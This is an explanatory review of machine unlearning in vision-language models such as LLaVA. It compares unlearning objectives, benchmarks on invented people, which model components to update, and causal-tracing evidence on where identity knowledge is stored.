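# Choosing which components of a vision-language model to unlearn in

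## What are the parts of a vision-language model, and what should unlearning remove?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model, or MLLM. Most open models join three networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a small projector maps those vectors into a form that a language model can process, and a language backbone, which is an ordinary large language model, takes the mapped vectors and the user's question and generates the reply.

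Machine unlearning means trying to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The usual motive is privacy, because web-scale training data contain faces, names and addresses, and European and Californian law gives people a right to have personal data deleted. A text-only model is a single network, but the developer of a vision-language model must also decide which of its three components to change, and that depends on exactly what the model is supposed to lose. Nearly all the evidence on this choice comes from open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters that researchers first trained to memorise information about invented people. It may not carry over to much larger models, or to real people who appeared in a model's original training data.

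### From photograph to answer

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that pairs a portrait of an invented woman with the question "What is the address of the person in this image?" The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is used in much of the unlearning literature. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder takes the portrait at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square.

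The projector maps each of these vectors to 4,096 numbers, the same length as the backbone's word vectors. It has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, found that this worked better than the single linear map in the original LLaVA. The backbone, Vicuna-7B, then receives the 576 image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. It produces the address token by token, and each token depends on the picture, the question and the part of the answer already written.

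With E for the encoder, P for the projector, B for the backbone, v for the picture and q for the question, the whole chain is

answer = B(P(E(v)), q)

and Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, write it the same way in other letters. A question without a picture takes a shorter route, answer = B(q), and never passes through E or P.

The three parts differ greatly in size. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives the layer counts below, and the parameter counts follow from the layer widths. For example, the projector has 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or about 21 million.

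| Part | Network in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L, 24 layers | about 300 million | 4% |
| Projector | two-layer perceptron | about 21 million | 0.3% |
| Language backbone | Vicuna-7B, 32 layers | about 6.7 billion | 95% |

They also differ in their training. *SVIT* (2023), a paper on training data for LLaVA, describes a recipe with two stages. Developers first train the projector alone on pairs of images and text, with the other two parts frozen, and then train the projector and the backbone together on questions and answers about pictures. The encoder keeps its original CLIP weights. If researchers use this recipe to teach a model about invented people, the encoder's weights can't contain anything about those people, although its output must still carry the information that distinguishes one face from another. Huo and colleagues nevertheless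 let the encoder change during unlearning, arguing that in real cases it may store visual concepts.

### What counts as having forgotten

The standard definition of unlearning, given in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta et al., 2026), divides the training data into a forget set F, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set R, which is everything else. The ideal result is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from R alone, and an unlearning method tries to approximate it without the computation that retraining requires. In the strict version, the probabilities of any outcome under unlearning and under retraining must each be at most e^ε times the other plus δ. The objectives commonly used for vision-language models do not guarantee this, and researchers judge them by the models' outputs. *On the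 Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia et al., 2026) adds that the model should also keep its general ability with images and text outside both sets.

Researchers can't retrain a large commercial model just to see what ideal unlearning would produce, so they set up a smaller test. They fine-tune an ordinary model on invented people until it answers questions about them, which gives the starting model, often called the vanilla model in papers. Then they try to make it forget a few of those people. Because the invented data are small, they can also fine-tune the ordinary model on R alone, which produces what *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) calls the gold model. On the *CLEAR* benchmark, the gold model scores 0.19 on the forget set without ever having seen it, presumably because some of the answers, or some of their wording, are easy to guess. The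 target for unlearning is therefore not zero, though it is below the starting model's score of 0.35.

Four benchmarks of this staged kind supply most of the results.

In **MLLMU-Bench** (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024, *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*), a model memorises 500 invented profiles, each with a synthetic portrait, and must then forget 5, 10 or 15 per cent of them. Each profile has seven questions about the portrait and seven in text alone, and a set of 153 real celebrities is used to check whether unlearning damages other knowledge. Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, free answers by word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L) and a GPT-4o factuality rating, and fill-in-the-blank sentences by exact match.

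**CLEAR** adds faces to the 200 invented authors in TOFU, an older text-only benchmark, and trains the model to memorise 3,770 captioned images and 4,000 text question-answer pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Dontsov and colleagues measure word overlap and the probability the model assigns to correct answers relative to wrong ones. They test the model separately on real celebrity faces and everyday visual questions.

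*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces **FIUBench**, which pairs 400 synthetic faces with invented personal details, health records and criminal histories. It includes 20 questions about each face, always asked with the picture. The scores measure how many keywords from the true answer appear in the reply, under both the original wording and paraphrases. A further test checks the token probabilities for traces of memorisation.

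**ReMem** covers only 20 invented people but has 2,560 training samples, because Kwon and colleagues found that models memorised the older benchmarks poorly. In 70 per cent of the questions the person's name appears beside the picture; in the rest the model must identify the person from the face. Besides exact matches and a GPT rating, Kwon and colleagues report Exposure, which ranks the true answer by likelihood among all the candidate answers in the data. A score of 100 means the true answer ranked first, 0 means it ranked last, and a random ranking would average 50.

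All four benchmarks test only information that a model learned in a short, recent round of fine-tuning, and leave out what it absorbed in pretraining. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark. Later benchmarks have begun to cover pretrained knowledge. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, which covers real-world knowledge, and describes PPU-Bench, which covers public figures whom models already know.

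### Four ways to push an answer out

The common unlearning objectives were first developed for text-only models, and all of them can be written using one quantity, L. Let S be a set of examples, each with a picture v, a question q and a correct answer a. Let L(S; θ) be the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct answers, where p is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to each token given the picture, the question and the preceding tokens. Ordinary training lowers L. Let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model.

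**Gradient ascent** simply runs training backwards on the forget set:

minimise −L(F; θ)

The gradient ascent formula has no term for the retain set and no upper bound, since −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. On CLEAR, gradient ascent lowered the forget score to 0.00, well below the gold model's 0.19, and the retain score from 0.51 to 0.00.

**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ that sets the balance:

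minimise −L(F; θ) + λ L(R; θ)

**KL minimisation** also protects the retain set, but by holding the model to its own earlier behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here for the next token:

minimise −L(F; θ) + average over R of KL(p(θ₀) ‖ p(θ))

A retain term does not guarantee that a model keeps its performance on the retain set. On CLEAR, both of these objectives also scored 0.00 on that set. On FIUBench, with a 3-billion-parameter model and early stopping, KL minimisation failed in the opposite way. Word overlap on the retain set stayed at 90.3, close to the 93.7 of a reference model trained only on that set, but the unlearned model still produced 41.2 per cent of the forget set's keywords, compared with 13.3 per cent for the reference model. It is therefore hard to predict how an objective will perform without knowing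 the model, the data and the stopping point.

**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, which Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei proposed for text-only models in 2024, deals with the runaway ascent directly. Let r be the probability of the whole correct answer under the current model divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, and let β be a positive constant:

minimise (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + r^β)

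The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the answer's log-probability times a factor 2r^β/(1 + r^β). When the two models agree, r and the factor are both 1, so NPO acts like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the factor shrinks towards zero and weakens the gradient. This slows the damage but doesn't always prevent it. On CLEAR, the retain score after NPO was 0.14.

The reference is normally the starting model, but Liu and colleagues and Huo and colleagues both describe it as a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. Such a reference never learned the answers, so r begins far above 1 and the factor begins near 2. The pressure eases only once the answer has become about as unlikely as it is for a model that was never trained on the person.

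None of the four formulas includes E, P or B. Each specifies a direction of change, but the developer still has to choose which weights to update. Two tools for making that choice recur.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices M and N. The model then computes with W + (α/k)MN, where k is the rank, the narrow dimension that M and N share. Kwon and colleagues use rank 64 and α = 128. At that rank, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 524,000 numbers, or 3 per cent of the original 16.8 million. Training can change only the parts of the model whose matrices receive this addition.

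The other is Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly each weight affects a given behaviour. In practice, researchers compute the gradient of the loss on a set of examples and square its value for each weight. A large result means that a small change to that weight would noticeably change the model's answers on those examples. Huo and colleagues calculate this separately for the material to be forgotten and the material to be protected, then apply the forgetting loss only to weights that matter at least as much for the material to be forgotten.

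### Two different things to remove

Kwon and colleagues split the question about the woman's address into two steps, identifying her from the picture and then recalling her address. The network may or may not compute the answer in that order. An unlearning method could break either step, and researchers disagree about which one it should break.

Huo and colleagues want a model that has unlearned a concept C, such as a person or a landmark, to fail questions about C when shown an image of it, but still answer unrelated visual questions and text-only questions about C. They argue that a vision-language model learns visual patterns on top of the facts in its backbone, and that the patterns are what is specific to this type of model. There is also a practical case for this *visual-only removal*. A politician's career is public knowledge that a model may as well keep, but a model that names strangers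 in street photographs is a hazard whatever else it knows.

The rival goal is *full removal*, which means the facts should be gone however anyone asks for them. Most benchmark builders choose this goal. Liu and colleagues designed their test for a developer who must remove a person's confidential information at both the visual and textual levels. Dontsov and colleagues want the unlearned model to fail both to answer questions about a persona and to recognise the face. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UMU-Bench*, treat inconsistent removal between text-only and multimodal questions as the defect to measure.

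Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, argue for the broadest removal, after which nobody could recover the person by name, by face or through relations to other people. They base this on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European data protection regulation, and on the regulation's definition of personal data as anything linked to an identifiable individual. This is their interpretation, and they cite no ruling that applies the right to model weights. Still, a model that gives a person's home address to anyone who types their name does not seem to satisfy a request to delete that address.

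Ma and colleagues don't fit neatly into either camp. They observe that a user who uploads a photograph has already seen the face, so trying to make the model unable to describe it is pointless and would harm the model's general ability to interpret images. They think unlearning should remove the name, address and medical history linked to the face. But they leave text-only questions to research on language models, so a method could do well on FIUBench whether or not the model can still recall those facts from text alone.

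People who disagree about what unlearning should remove also read the same results differently. On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Huo and colleagues ran gradient ascent on picture questions only. Accuracy on picture questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 45.8 to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on text questions about the same people fell from 38.4 to 32.5. For visual-only removal this is a poor result, because the method removed more of the textual knowledge it should have kept than of the visual knowledge it was meant to remove. Someone who wants full removal would count both drops as progress. Huo and colleagues' own method, MMUnlearner, reached 31.2 on picture questions and 34.2 on text questions, and the two camps disagree about whether the remaining text accuracy is a success or a failure. Sun and colleagues report that much about a person can still be recovered after unlearning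 with variants of MMUnlearner, but that result partly reflects this difference in purpose.

A text-only question passes through the backbone but not the encoder or the projector. If the developer freezes the backbone, the answers to such questions therefore stay exactly the same, whatever happens to the other two parts. This automatically satisfies the third condition of Huo and colleagues, but it makes full removal impossible. Removing the facts from text answers as well requires changing the backbone (or putting a filter around the model, which is no longer unlearning). Visual-only removal can change any of the three parts, as long as any change to the backbone preserves the text answers.

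Once the backbone does change, how far forgetting spreads between text questions and picture questions has to be measured. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model learned facts from written descriptions and another learned them from images, and the researchers then applied gradient ascent to each model in each form. Unlearning in the form the model had learned from lowered accuracy about equally on both kinds of question, while unlearning in the other form had an uneven effect. Wang (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested the removal of hazardous knowledge in three architectures and also found that forgetting spreads unevenly and incompletely between text and vision. Unlearning with picture questions alone may therefore not be enough to remove the facts from text answers, and it may also damage those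 answers more than a developer who wanted only the face forgotten can accept.

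## What happens when the same method is applied to each part in turn?

A researcher can find out which part of a model to change by keeping the model, the data and the forgetting loss fixed and varying only which weights the loss may update. Three comparisons that do this with data about invented people have largely consistent results for the vision encoder and the projector, but their results for the language backbone appear to conflict.

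Comparisons that apply the same method to each part are less even than they look. The backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 300 times as many parameters as its projector, so the same learning rate and number of steps may change one part much more than another. Unlearning in a part can seem to do little damage only because it hasn't yet made the model forget much. Scores for what the model kept therefore have to be read alongside scores for what it forgot.

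### Three comparisons on invented people

Ma and colleagues ran gradient difference on LLaVA-Phi-Mini-3B after training it on the people in FIUBench. The forget set had 400 questions about 20 of the 400 faces, and each forgetting example was paired with a random example from the retain set. They used LoRA at rank 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002 for up to eight epochs, and stopped early based on the training loss to avoid ruining the model. With 128 examples per update, eight passes through the forget set take only about 25 updates. They tried updating four sets of components: the encoder with the projector, the projector alone, the backbone alone, and the projector with the backbone.

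They measure forgetting in this comparison with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on particular examples. The attack looks at the least likely tokens in each answer, because memorised text contains few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A lower score means weaker traces of the training examples, and a model trained only on the retain set scores 12.3. Their other measure, model utility, averages four scores. Three of these (word overlap, a GPT rating and the preference for true answers over false ones) come from questions about the retained people. The fourth is accuracy on two general tests, MME and POPE. MME covers perception tasks such as counting and naming colours, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

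Huo and colleagues compared unlearning in different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench. They used their own method, MMUnlearner, which masks the forgetting loss so that it reaches only selected weights. Training on picture questions alone, they updated the backbone with the projector, the encoder alone, or everything together. They had also let the encoder change when they taught the model about the invented people, which standard LLaVA training doesn't do, so in this experiment the encoder may have stored information about those people.

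Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) used the largest of the three models, LLaVA-1.5-13B, in *PULSE*. They taught it about 100 people from MLLMU-Bench and then tried to make it forget 50 of them. Each person had five questions with a portrait and five in text alone. For the unlearning, they used plain gradient ascent, with no term to protect the other 50 people, and trained either the backbone alone or the backbone and the projector. They measured general visual ability with MMBench, a standard test that includes object recognition and chart reading.

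The table gives the results. Except for the FIUBench attack scores and combined utility, the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Comparison | Parts trained | Forget set, with picture (lower is better) | Forget set, text only | Retain set, picture / text | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, FIUBench | Reference: trained on retain set only | 12.3 (attack) | not tested | 88.6 (combined utility) | included in utility |
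| | Encoder + projector | 16.5 | not tested | 58.1 | included |
| | Projector | 12.6 | not tested | 61.0 | included |
| | Backbone | 18.8 | not tested | 64.8 | included |
| | Projector + backbone | 13.0 | not tested | 61.6 | included |
| Huo and colleagues, MLLMU-Bench | Starting model | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 / 37.5 | 47.4 (celebrities) |
| | Backbone + projector | 30.4 | 33.4 | 43.2 / 36.9 | 46.5 |
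| | Encoder | 33.6 | 33.0 | 42.4 / 37.5 | 38.3 |
| | All | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 / 35.1 | 46.7 |
| Kawakami and colleagues, PULSE | Starting model | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 / 76.8 | 75.1 (MMBench) |
| | Projector + backbone | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 / 29.2 | 71.1 |
| | Backbone | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 / 34.4 | 48.8 |

Low scores in the text-only column count as success for full removal and as damage for visual-only removal.

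### The encoder costs the most and gains little

On FIUBench, training the encoder together with the projector gave worse results on both measures than training the projector alone. The attack score was 16.5 instead of 12.6, and utility was 58.1 instead of 61.0. Ma and colleagues say that training both makes forgetting easier but substantially harms performance on general images. Their numbers don't support the claim about forgetting very well, since only training the backbone alone gave a higher attack score.

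The harm to accuracy on general images is plausible, but the published comparison doesn't separate it from the other components of utility. General accuracy makes up a quarter of the average. If the three scores for retained people had stayed the same, the 2.9-point difference from the projector-only run would mean that general accuracy fell by almost 12 points. But the difference could also come entirely from lower scores for retained people.

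When Huo and colleagues trained only the encoder, accuracy on MLLMU-Bench's pictures of real celebrities fell from 47.4 to 38.3 per cent. It fell by less than a percentage point in the other two settings. The benchmark has five picture questions for each of 153 celebrities, so the encoder-only drop amounts to about 70 more wrong answers.

The differences in forgetting are much smaller. The three scores of 30.4, 31.2 and 33.6 per cent are consistent with a forget set of 125 questions, five for each of 25 people. If so, the models still answered 38, 39 and 42 questions correctly, and a gap of four questions is too small to rank the settings confidently. Huo and colleagues call all three competitive and single out only the encoder's effect on real-world images.

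They attribute that effect to the mask, because they didn't include real-world images in the data to protect when they computed which encoder weights the forgetting loss could change. But this can't be the whole explanation if they used the same encoder mask when training everything together, because accuracy on celebrities fell only to 46.7 per cent in that run. Perhaps changes to the backbone accounted for most of the loss's improvement in that run, and the encoder changed less. Measuring how much the encoder's weights changed in each run would test this, and so would adding real-world images to the mask's protected data and training the encoder alone again.

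Another problem with the encoder-only row is that text scores changed, even though text-only questions bypass the encoder and training it alone should leave every text answer as it was. Accuracy fell from 38.4 to 33.0 per cent on text questions about the forgotten people and from 54.9 to 51.1 per cent on those about celebrities. Only the text score for retained people did not change, staying at 37.5 per cent. Huo and colleagues don't explain the changes in their discussion of these results.

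Other weights may also have changed. MMUnlearner's mask restricts the forgetting loss but not the ordinary training on the retain set, so retain training could change the backbone even if the mask were limited to the encoder. In that case, the row doesn't test the encoder alone. Alternatively, the text test may have included an image, or the scores may vary by several points between evaluations. If they vary that much, the small differences in forgetting mean even less than the question counts suggest, although a nine-point loss on celebrity pictures would still be hard to dismiss.

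Huo and colleagues' published comparison trains the encoder without the projector, which it groups with the backbone. The result is therefore evidence against training the encoder alone, but it does not show how well training both the encoder and projector, or only the projector, would work. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) nevertheless cites the experiment for the broader claim that training only the encoder and projector balances forgetting and utility less well than training the whole model.

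### The projector makes picture questions easier to forget

FIUBench does include a projector-only run, and it did surprisingly well. Its attack score of 12.6 is close to the 12.3 of the reference model, which never learned about the people in the forget set. Training the backbone as well gave 13.0. That difference is too small to matter, because FIUBench reports 12.6 in its main results and 13.0 in its comparison of parts for what appears to be the same setup, gradient difference applied to the projector and backbone of the same model. Utility was also nearly equal, at 61.0 and 61.6.

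Changing the backbone therefore added nothing on these measures. But FIUBench has no text-only questions, so the projector-only result isn't evidence that this setting removes the facts altogether. Ma and colleagues trained the projector and the backbone together in their other experiments, partly because vision-language models are usually trained this way to follow instructions.

PULSE reports an effect in the same direction on picture questions. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 78.0 to 24.8 per cent when only the backbone could change, and to 9.6 per cent when the projector could change too. The text scores were similar, at 33.2 and 35.2 per cent, a difference of five questions in 250. This is expected, since text questions also bypass the projector.

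Kawakami and colleagues are worried by the gap between 9.6 and 35.2 per cent. A model might fail to name a person's home town from a photograph but still give it when a user types the person's name, which would mean that unlearning had broken the link between the picture and the facts without removing the facts. They point out that text was also more resistant to unlearning when only the backbone changed, so the projector can't be the whole cause.

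The gap is real, but it probably overstates how much textual knowledge survived. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, guessing would score 25 per cent, so a fall from 76.8 to 35.2 would remove most of the model's advantage over guessing. The picture score of 9.6 would be far below guessing, whereas a model that had only lost the facts should still pick the right option about a quarter of the time. A score this low suggests that gradient ascent had trained the model to avoid the right answers, or to stop giving usable answers to this type of question.

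Accuracy fell almost as much for the people the model was supposed to remember. With the projector and backbone trained, it dropped from 70.0 to 14.8 per cent on picture questions about them and from 76.8 to 29.2 per cent on text questions. The model did worse on text questions about these people than on those about the people it was supposed to forget. Kawakami and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to the similarity between the two groups, which both consist of invented profiles with the same kinds of questions. Training the projector and backbone preserved most of the model's MMBench score and left object recognition and chart reading mostly intact, but it damaged answers about invented people in general, not just the people chosen for removal.

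In FIUBench, other choices affected forgetting more than the choice of parts did. The attack score ranged from 12.6 to 18.8 across the four settings. Ma and colleagues also trained the projector and the backbone using gradient difference with GPT-written profiles of the people in place of the original questions and answers. This gave an attack score of 50.1 and utility of 73.5. With the original questions, KL minimisation gave an attack score of 42.1 and training the model to refuse gave 64.2, though both used higher learning rates. A poor choice of forgetting data could therefore weaken forgetting far more than a poor choice between the projector and the backbone.

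### Why FIUBench and PULSE disagree about the backbone

In both studies, training the backbone alone removed less of what the model can answer from a picture, but the side effects seem to differ. On FIUBench, the backbone-only run had the highest utility of the four, 64.8. In PULSE, it did the most damage to general visual ability, lowering the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8, while training the projector as well lowered it only to 71.1.

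Kawakami and colleagues hypothesize that a model with a trainable projector can satisfy the forgetting loss by breaking the alignment between image and text. If the projector is frozen, they suggest, training has to change the backbone instead, which disturbs abilities that other tasks need. They leave a proper test to later work. The hypothesis doesn't explain the FIUBench result, where the backbone-only run had the highest utility even though its projector was also frozen.

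Part of the contradiction comes from the word "utility". Three quarters of the FIUBench score concerns people in the retain set and only a quarter concerns general images, whereas MMBench is entirely about general ability. In PULSE, too, the backbone-only run preserved more about the retained people: 29.2 per cent on picture questions against 14.8, and 34.4 on text questions against 29.2. Suppose we combine the PULSE results in the FIUBench proportions, with three quarters of the weight on picture questions about retained people and one quarter on MMBench. The backbone-only run then scores

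0.75 × 29.2 + 0.25 × 48.8 = 34.1

and the run with both parts scores

0.75 × 14.8 + 0.25 × 71.1 = 28.9

The backbone alone now comes out ahead in PULSE, as it does on FIUBench. This calculation is rough, because word overlap and GPT ratings are not the same as multiple-choice accuracy, but it shows that the two sets of results can be compatible. Ma and colleagues don't report general accuracy separately when they compare parts, so their results don't contradict the finding that backbone-only training hurts accuracy on general images. The backbone-only model may have been the worst of their four on MME and POPE and still had the best average.

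Backbone-only training on FIUBench left utility at 64.8, compared with 88.6 for the reference model, which was trained only on the retain set. It "kept utility" only relative to the other settings, which lost somewhat more.

Other differences between the studies could matter, but both comparisons concern facts that the model had recently learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. PULSE also includes a separate experiment on celebrities whom the model already knew. Unlearning them destroyed more than 90 per cent of the model's MMBench performance, compared with at most about 10 per cent for the invented people, so a comparison of parts based on celebrities could hardly be compared with FIUBench. The scores in PULSE's comparison of parts indicate that it used the invented people. Scores such as 76.8 and 9.6 fit the 250 questions about 50 invented people, whereas the celebrity forget set had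 only 20 people, or 100 questions of each type, and would give whole percentages.

The objective did differ, since only gradient difference has a retain term. Ma and colleagues tested both objectives on their smaller model. General accuracy, apparently scaled so that the reference model scores 100, was 79.5 after gradient difference and 60.8 after gradient ascent. The retain term clearly protects general accuracy as well as what the model knows about the retained people, so a backbone-only run without it may well do more harm than one with it. But the missing term can't by itself explain the gap within PULSE, because the run with the projector also lacked it and lost only four points on MMBench.

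The model matters as well. Ma and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, with the same learning rate for gradient ascent. General accuracy fell to 0.00 after gradient ascent. After gradient difference it was 52.1, against 79.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The two models differ in design as well as size, so size may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues compared the parts only in the smaller model. The 13-billion-parameter model in PULSE lost much less after gradient ascent on its projector and backbone, keeping 95 per cent of its MMBench score. With so much variation between models under similar objectives, an ordering of parts found in one may easily change in another.

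The effect of the learning rate is unknown. Ma and colleagues used 0.00002, and Kawakami and colleagues don't report theirs. Neither study varied the rate separately for each part, although a rate that suits the 21 million weights in the projector may not suit the several billion in the backbone.

The stopping point is a more promising explanation. Ma and colleagues stopped early, and found that longer training improved forgetting but reduced utility with every loss based on gradient ascent. Their backbone-only run ended with an attack score of 18.8, well short of the reference. Training it further to reach 13 would probably have reduced its 3.2-point lead in utility over the run with both parts, and perhaps eliminated it. Kawakami and colleagues report no stopping rule, but they found that repeated training was destructive. Removing 50 people in five successive batches of ten nearly wiped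 out MMBench performance and accuracy on retained people, whereas removing all 50 at once left most of the MMBench score intact. If damage to the backbone builds up late, a short run like the one on FIUBench could end before it appears.

The PULSE result deserves more weight on general visual ability. Its backbone-only model forgot less from pictures and lost more on MMBench, so stopping both runs at equal forgetting would probably widen the gap. The FIUBench result doesn't support the backbone in the same way, because its backbone-only run kept more utility but also forgot less. But the PULSE finding rests on one published run per setting, in one model, with an objective that destroyed most of the model's knowledge about the people it was supposed to retain. Developers have good reason to test a model on general images before relying on backbone-only training, though the same damage might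 not occur with a retain term and an earlier stop.

A fairly small experiment could settle this. A researcher would start from the same model each time, train one part per run with a learning rate tuned for that part, and stop every run when accuracy on the forgotten people reached the same level, such as the accuracy of a model trained only on the retain set. Reporting MMBench scores and accuracy on retained people separately would then show how much performance each choice loses for the same amount of forgetting. Repeating the experiment with and without a retain term would show whether the backbone is fragile in general or only under plain gradient ascent.

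### Comparing the parts on harmful answers

Developers may also want a model to forget how to help with violence or crime. Jain, VCR and Balasubramanian (2026) designed a component-wise unlearning study for this purpose in their CVPR workshop paper, *On the Role of Vision and Language in Harmful Response Generation*. They drew the material to be forgotten, or forget set, from the model itself, LLaVA-1.5-7B, so that it would match harmful knowledge the model already had. This avoids having to teach the model invented facts first.

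The data was built in four stages. LLaVA first wrote phrases of two to four words about a harmful category, covering its types, methods, tools, settings and participants. Because the model requires an image, it was given a blank placeholder and told to ignore it. LLaVA then turned each phrase into four scene descriptions, and an image generator, FLUX.2-klein-4B, produced a photorealistic picture of each. Finally, LLaVA answered questions about every picture. Three were neutral, such as what was visible in the background, and the others asked for harmful information, such as the steps or equipment needed for the activity shown.

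Pairing harmful and neutral questions about the same picture helps in comparing components. If unlearning merely stopped the encoder or projector from transmitting the scene, the model would fail both kinds of question, but if it removed only the dangerous instructions, the model would still describe the picture. The comparisons on invented people lack such a direct control, because they test the model on other portraits or unrelated images but not on the visible contents of the portraits to be forgotten.

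The data also have a weakness as a test of forgetting. LLaVA generated the phrases, scenes and answers, so the forget set can contain only what the model produced in response to those prompts. Harmful knowledge that other wording would elicit may be missing from both the training data and any test built the same way.

Faces and harmful instructions may also call for changes to different parts. Changing the projector may be enough to stop a model from recognising a portrait and therefore from giving the person's address. But instructions for a dangerous activity can remain in the backbone even if the model no longer recognises a picture of that activity. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that training the backbone alone reduced harmful answers to picture prompts more than training the vision encoder or the fusion layers alone, in all three models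 tested.

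## Where does the model store what it knows about a person in a picture?

Making a model forget something by changing one part of it doesn't prove that the part held the knowledge. Damage to the vision encoder can stop a model from giving a woman's address even if the encoder only passed on the shape of her face. To find where the knowledge is, researchers have to measure what happens inside the network, and what they find depends partly on how the model learned about the person.

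### Identifying the person and recalling the facts

In the usual account, the visual side first identifies the person in the picture, and the backbone then retrieves facts about that person, much as it would if the user had typed the name. Kwon and colleagues split the question about the woman's address into the same two stages.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, gave early evidence about the backbone. They studied LLaVA and a vision-language version of Phi-2 as released, without teaching them about invented people. They used causal tracing, a method from research on text-only models that restores one activation (a vector the network computes on the way to its answer) in a corrupted run to see whether the lost answer returns.

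Each layer of the backbone has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Earlier work on text-only models suggested that facts are stored in the MLP blocks of the middle layers.

Suppose the picture shows the Space Needle and the question is which city "this building" is in. Basu and colleagues replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which meant the model no longer needed the picture and lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability recovered. Recovery was strongest for MLP layers 1 to 4 in LLaVA-7B and for layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model with the same backbone.

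Basu and colleagues also measured how much information each position received from the others through attention. Only about the last 36 of the 576 image vectors passed much information to the early layers, and attention in layers 16 and 17 carried it to the end of the question, where the answer begins. As a check, they edited one early MLP layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 per cent.

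All of this concerns the second stage. Basu and colleagues traced only the layers of the backbone and took the image vectors as given, so they did not test whether the visual side identifies the person.

*MERLOT Reserve* (2022), a paper on a model of video and sound, reports that CLIP could name celebrities from their pictures with 86 per cent accuracy. CLIP does this by comparing a vector for the picture with vectors for the candidate names, so the picture's vector must differ from one celebrity to another. LLaVA keeps CLIP's image network, so it probably receives enough information to tell many celebrities apart. It has to learn again which face goes with which name because it discards CLIP's text network.

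CLIP may be worse at identifying people who aren't famous, because its score for celebrities may mostly reflect how often their captioned photographs appear on the web. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), which describes a system for remembering the people and things in a user's life, calls vision-language models "strong localizers but weak identity encoders". The system uses such a model only to find the right region of the image, and a separate specialist network identifies who or what is there.

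### Names act early and faces act later

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, applied three tests to LLaVA-1.5-7B after it had learned about the invented people in MLLMU-Bench. The first was causal tracing. For a question such as "Where does this person live?", they corrupted the picture itself by swapping the portrait for another person's. For text questions, they swapped only the name.

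They scored each run by the log-probability of the whole correct answer a, given the picture v and the question q:

S = Σ log p(aₜ | earlier answer tokens, v, q)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The indirect effect of a block is the amount of this score that returns when its original activations replace the corrupted ones:

IE = S(restored) − S(corrupted)

With natural logarithms, an effect of 2 means the restoration made the correct answer about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. Ko and colleagues calculated this effect for each layer, for the attention and MLP blocks separately, and for several groups of positions, such as the image or the name. They restored all positions in a group at once.

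When Ko and colleagues swapped names, the MLP effect was largest at the name, in layers 0 to 5, but when they swapped portraits, it was largest at the image positions, in layers 7 to 12. In both cases, the attention effect peaked at the last position before the answer, in middle to late layers, which suggests that attention gathers the information there for the reply. Ko and colleagues think that a name can affect the answer in early layers through its surface form, while the model must combine information from many image positions before a face has an effect. Tracing in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B gave broadly similar results.

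A strict version of the two-stage account doesn't easily explain the delay. If the visual side fully identified the person, we might expect the image vectors to work like a name and take effect in the first few layers. Instead, several layers of the backbone process the picture first. The backbone may do part of the identifying, or the encoder may have already distinguished the person, but in a form that the backbone needs several layers to make usable. Tracing can't separate these explanations, because restoring the activations would bring back the answer in either case.

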